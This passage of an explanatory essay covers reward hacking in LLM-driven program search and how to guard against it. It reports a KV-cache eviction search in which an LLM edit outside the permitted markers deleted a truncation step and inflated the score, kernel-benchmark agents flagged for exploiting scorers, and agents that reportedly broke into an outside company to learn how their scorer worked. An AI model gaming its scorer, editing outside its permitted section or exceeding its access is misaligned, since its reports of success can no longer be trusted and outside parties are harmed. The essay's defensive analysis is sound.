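A language model stores intermediate results for every token of a long prompt in a memory called the KV cache. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to search for rules for choosing which tokens' results to discard. With its full cache, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 95.7 on RULER, a benchmark of long-prompt tasks. With either of two evolved programs, it scored 95.6, although the programs were supposed to discard 88% of the cache.

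The researchers thought this was suspiciously close, so they inspected which tokens the programs kept and found that both kept all of them. The original code arranged the tokens so that the k most important came last, then returned only those k. An edit had deleted the instruction that cut the list, and the scorer never checked the list's length.

After Poudel and colleagues restored the missing instruction, one program scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, both below the 70.6 scored by an existing hand-designed method. The flawed scorer had given both programs the same high mark. The repaired scorer checks that a program keeps the required number of tokens, with no repeats. It marks any other output as invalid and gives it no quality score.

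The second failure occurred in a run of 1,500 rounds. Markers in the program showed which section the model was allowed to edit, and the code that selected tokens lay outside them. But OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers when it applied edits, and its default prompt did not mention them to the model. In round 1,264, an edit outside the markers removed the same instruction as before. The new program scored 95.6 and became the leader. A genuine program from round 1,073 had scored 90.7, but the search did not retain it, and the researchers had to go back to the earlier result.

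A length check would have stopped both failures. Enforcing the lock would have stopped only the second, because the selection code was editable in the first. Poudel and colleagues recommend checking outputs, rejecting edits outside the permitted section and telling the model where that section is. They also suggest using a model that reasons before it edits, which they say is more likely to follow an unenforced rule, but they did not test this.

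Nobody knows whether the model deleted the instruction by mistake or to raise the score. The scaffold would have selected the program either way. The researchers noticed the problem because they knew the score with a full cache and didn't expect a heavily reduced cache to match it. An exploit that raised the score to 88 might have looked like a discovery. Late detection also wasted a lot of computing time, because a run of this length could occupy a powerful GPU for up to a week.

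Restricting edits can limit what a search finds. In early runs, programs chose tokens by combining five signals, such as how much attention a token had received. The score stalled at 83.6 even though the programs had to discard only 12% of the cache. The researchers then reviewed the literature and changed the available signals, which produced most of the improvement. Their new starting program scored about 91.2 while discarding 83% of the cache, and further evolution added only 0.2.

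A tighter restriction can also help. When the researchers limited edits to the scoring formula and made the better signals explicit there, one run reached 90.1. An earlier search with more editable code reached 73.4 at the same compression level and never used those signals. Since the researchers changed two things at once, the comparison doesn't show how much the narrower section contributed. Engineers also still have to know which part of the program to make editable.

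The best rule also failed a wider check without exploiting anything. In an exploratory test with questions about long books, it scored 0.02 after discarding 75% of the cache, compared with 0.34 for an existing method and 0.40 for the full cache. RULER rewards finding particular items in a long text, and the search had produced a rule that keeps the tokens useful for that task. A final reviewer who tested the rule only on RULER would have approved it for uses where it works badly.

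### Easy checks that someone still has to write

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Let the Barbarians In* that research on the performance of computer systems suits search scaffolds unusually well. A researcher can run a candidate on a simulator, measure its speed and easily check that it still does its job, for example that a load balancer has scheduled every task. The programs are often short enough to read, and the researchers say they readily understood the solutions in all ten of their case studies. Most searches took a few hours, and each cost no more than $30. At that scale, it is practical for an expert to do a final review.

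But an easy check protects a search only if someone includes it, and the transaction scorer in the IBM audit lacked one. Cheng and colleagues warn that solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators" and call for varied test sets and robust verification.

The three scaffolds they compared screen candidates differently. OpenEvolve evaluates every program fully and has no separate check for correctness. GEPA first requires an improvement on a small set of examples, and only then runs the full evaluation. ShinkaEvolve allows only correct programs to become parents. With GPT-5 and 100 rounds per run, the paper's results table gives GEPA the best average on five of the ten tasks, OpenEvolve on four and ShinkaEvolve on one. (The text gives different counts.)

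These results are not evidence that a correctness check harms a search. Several of the differences are smaller than the variation among each scaffold's three runs, and the scaffolds also choose parents and write prompts differently. The comparison ranks programs by the scorer's output, so it can't measure the benefit of a screen that rejects programs with falsely high scores.

### Several layers for GPU kernels

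*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia combined several kinds of oversight to build a benchmark of 235 GPU programming problems. Human experts and language models reviewed each problem, and the researchers ran every reference solution to check its results. As in the Gemini project, they also used a search to test its own objective, by setting an AI agent to work on each candidate problem. When the agent achieved a high speed by exploiting an ambiguity in a problem's definition, the researchers removed that problem.

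The scorer also has protections. It fixes the GPU's clock speed so a kernel can't seem faster because the chip ran faster. It clears a fast memory between measurements so a kernel can't benefit from data left by an earlier run. Each kernel runs in a separate process from the code that evaluates it. An automatic check also serves as a simple candidate screen by looking for common exploits in the source code.

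The score itself uses a physical limit. A kernel has to perform a certain number of calculations and move a certain amount of data, and the hardware can do each only so fast. In its simplest form,

shortest possible time = the larger of (calculations / peak calculation rate) and (data moved / peak data rate)

A score of 0.5 means a kernel matches a fixed software baseline, and 1 means it reaches the hardware limit. This scale avoids the slow-reference problem that *KernelBench-Verified* had to correct. The limit can also expose exploits. If a kernel has to move 4 gigabytes on a chip that moves 4,000 gigabytes per second, it needs at least a millisecond. A measured time of 0.2 milliseconds would mean the kernel skipped work, or the timer or the calculated limit was wrong. An exploit that runs no faster than the hardware allows would still need another check.

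Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agent's submissions on the final 235 problems as reward hacking, even though they had already removed the problems with known loopholes. If submissions were independent, a pool of 16 would contain at least one flagged candidate 92% of the time. They probably aren't independent, because some problems are more prone to exploits than others. The 14.5% also excludes any exploits the checks missed and may include false alarms. Because it comes from one agent on one benchmark, users of other scaffolds can't use it to predict how many exploits they will see.

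### What a final reviewer can still prevent

Several of these users discovered an exploit by examining a winning candidate. They could take their time because a mathematical formula or a cache rule does no harm before it is reviewed. They could also check the score against something else, such as a known ceiling, a picture or a new test case. After finding a fault, they usually repaired the scorer and searched again instead of taking the runner-up. That made sense for them because the flawed score had guided the whole search, and the runner-up might well use the same exploit.

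As coding agents take on longer tasks, Bäuerle and colleagues expect software developers to work in a similar way, spending more time on tests and on checking changes. But approving a coding agent's actions is usually different from reviewing the winner of a search, because the agent typically proposes one action that no scorer has chosen from a large pool. The action may be wrong, but it doesn't have the extra error that comes from picking the highest of many scores. A reviewer who does well with single proposals may therefore do worse with search winners. If the reviewer rejects the action, the agent also has to propose something new, because it has no ranked list to fall back on.

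The research organisation METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under test had broken into an outside company in July, apparently to learn how their scorer worked. A reviewer who checked only the final result could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened while the agents were still working. When candidates can act on the outside world, engineers have to restrict the candidates' network access and permissions before the search starts.
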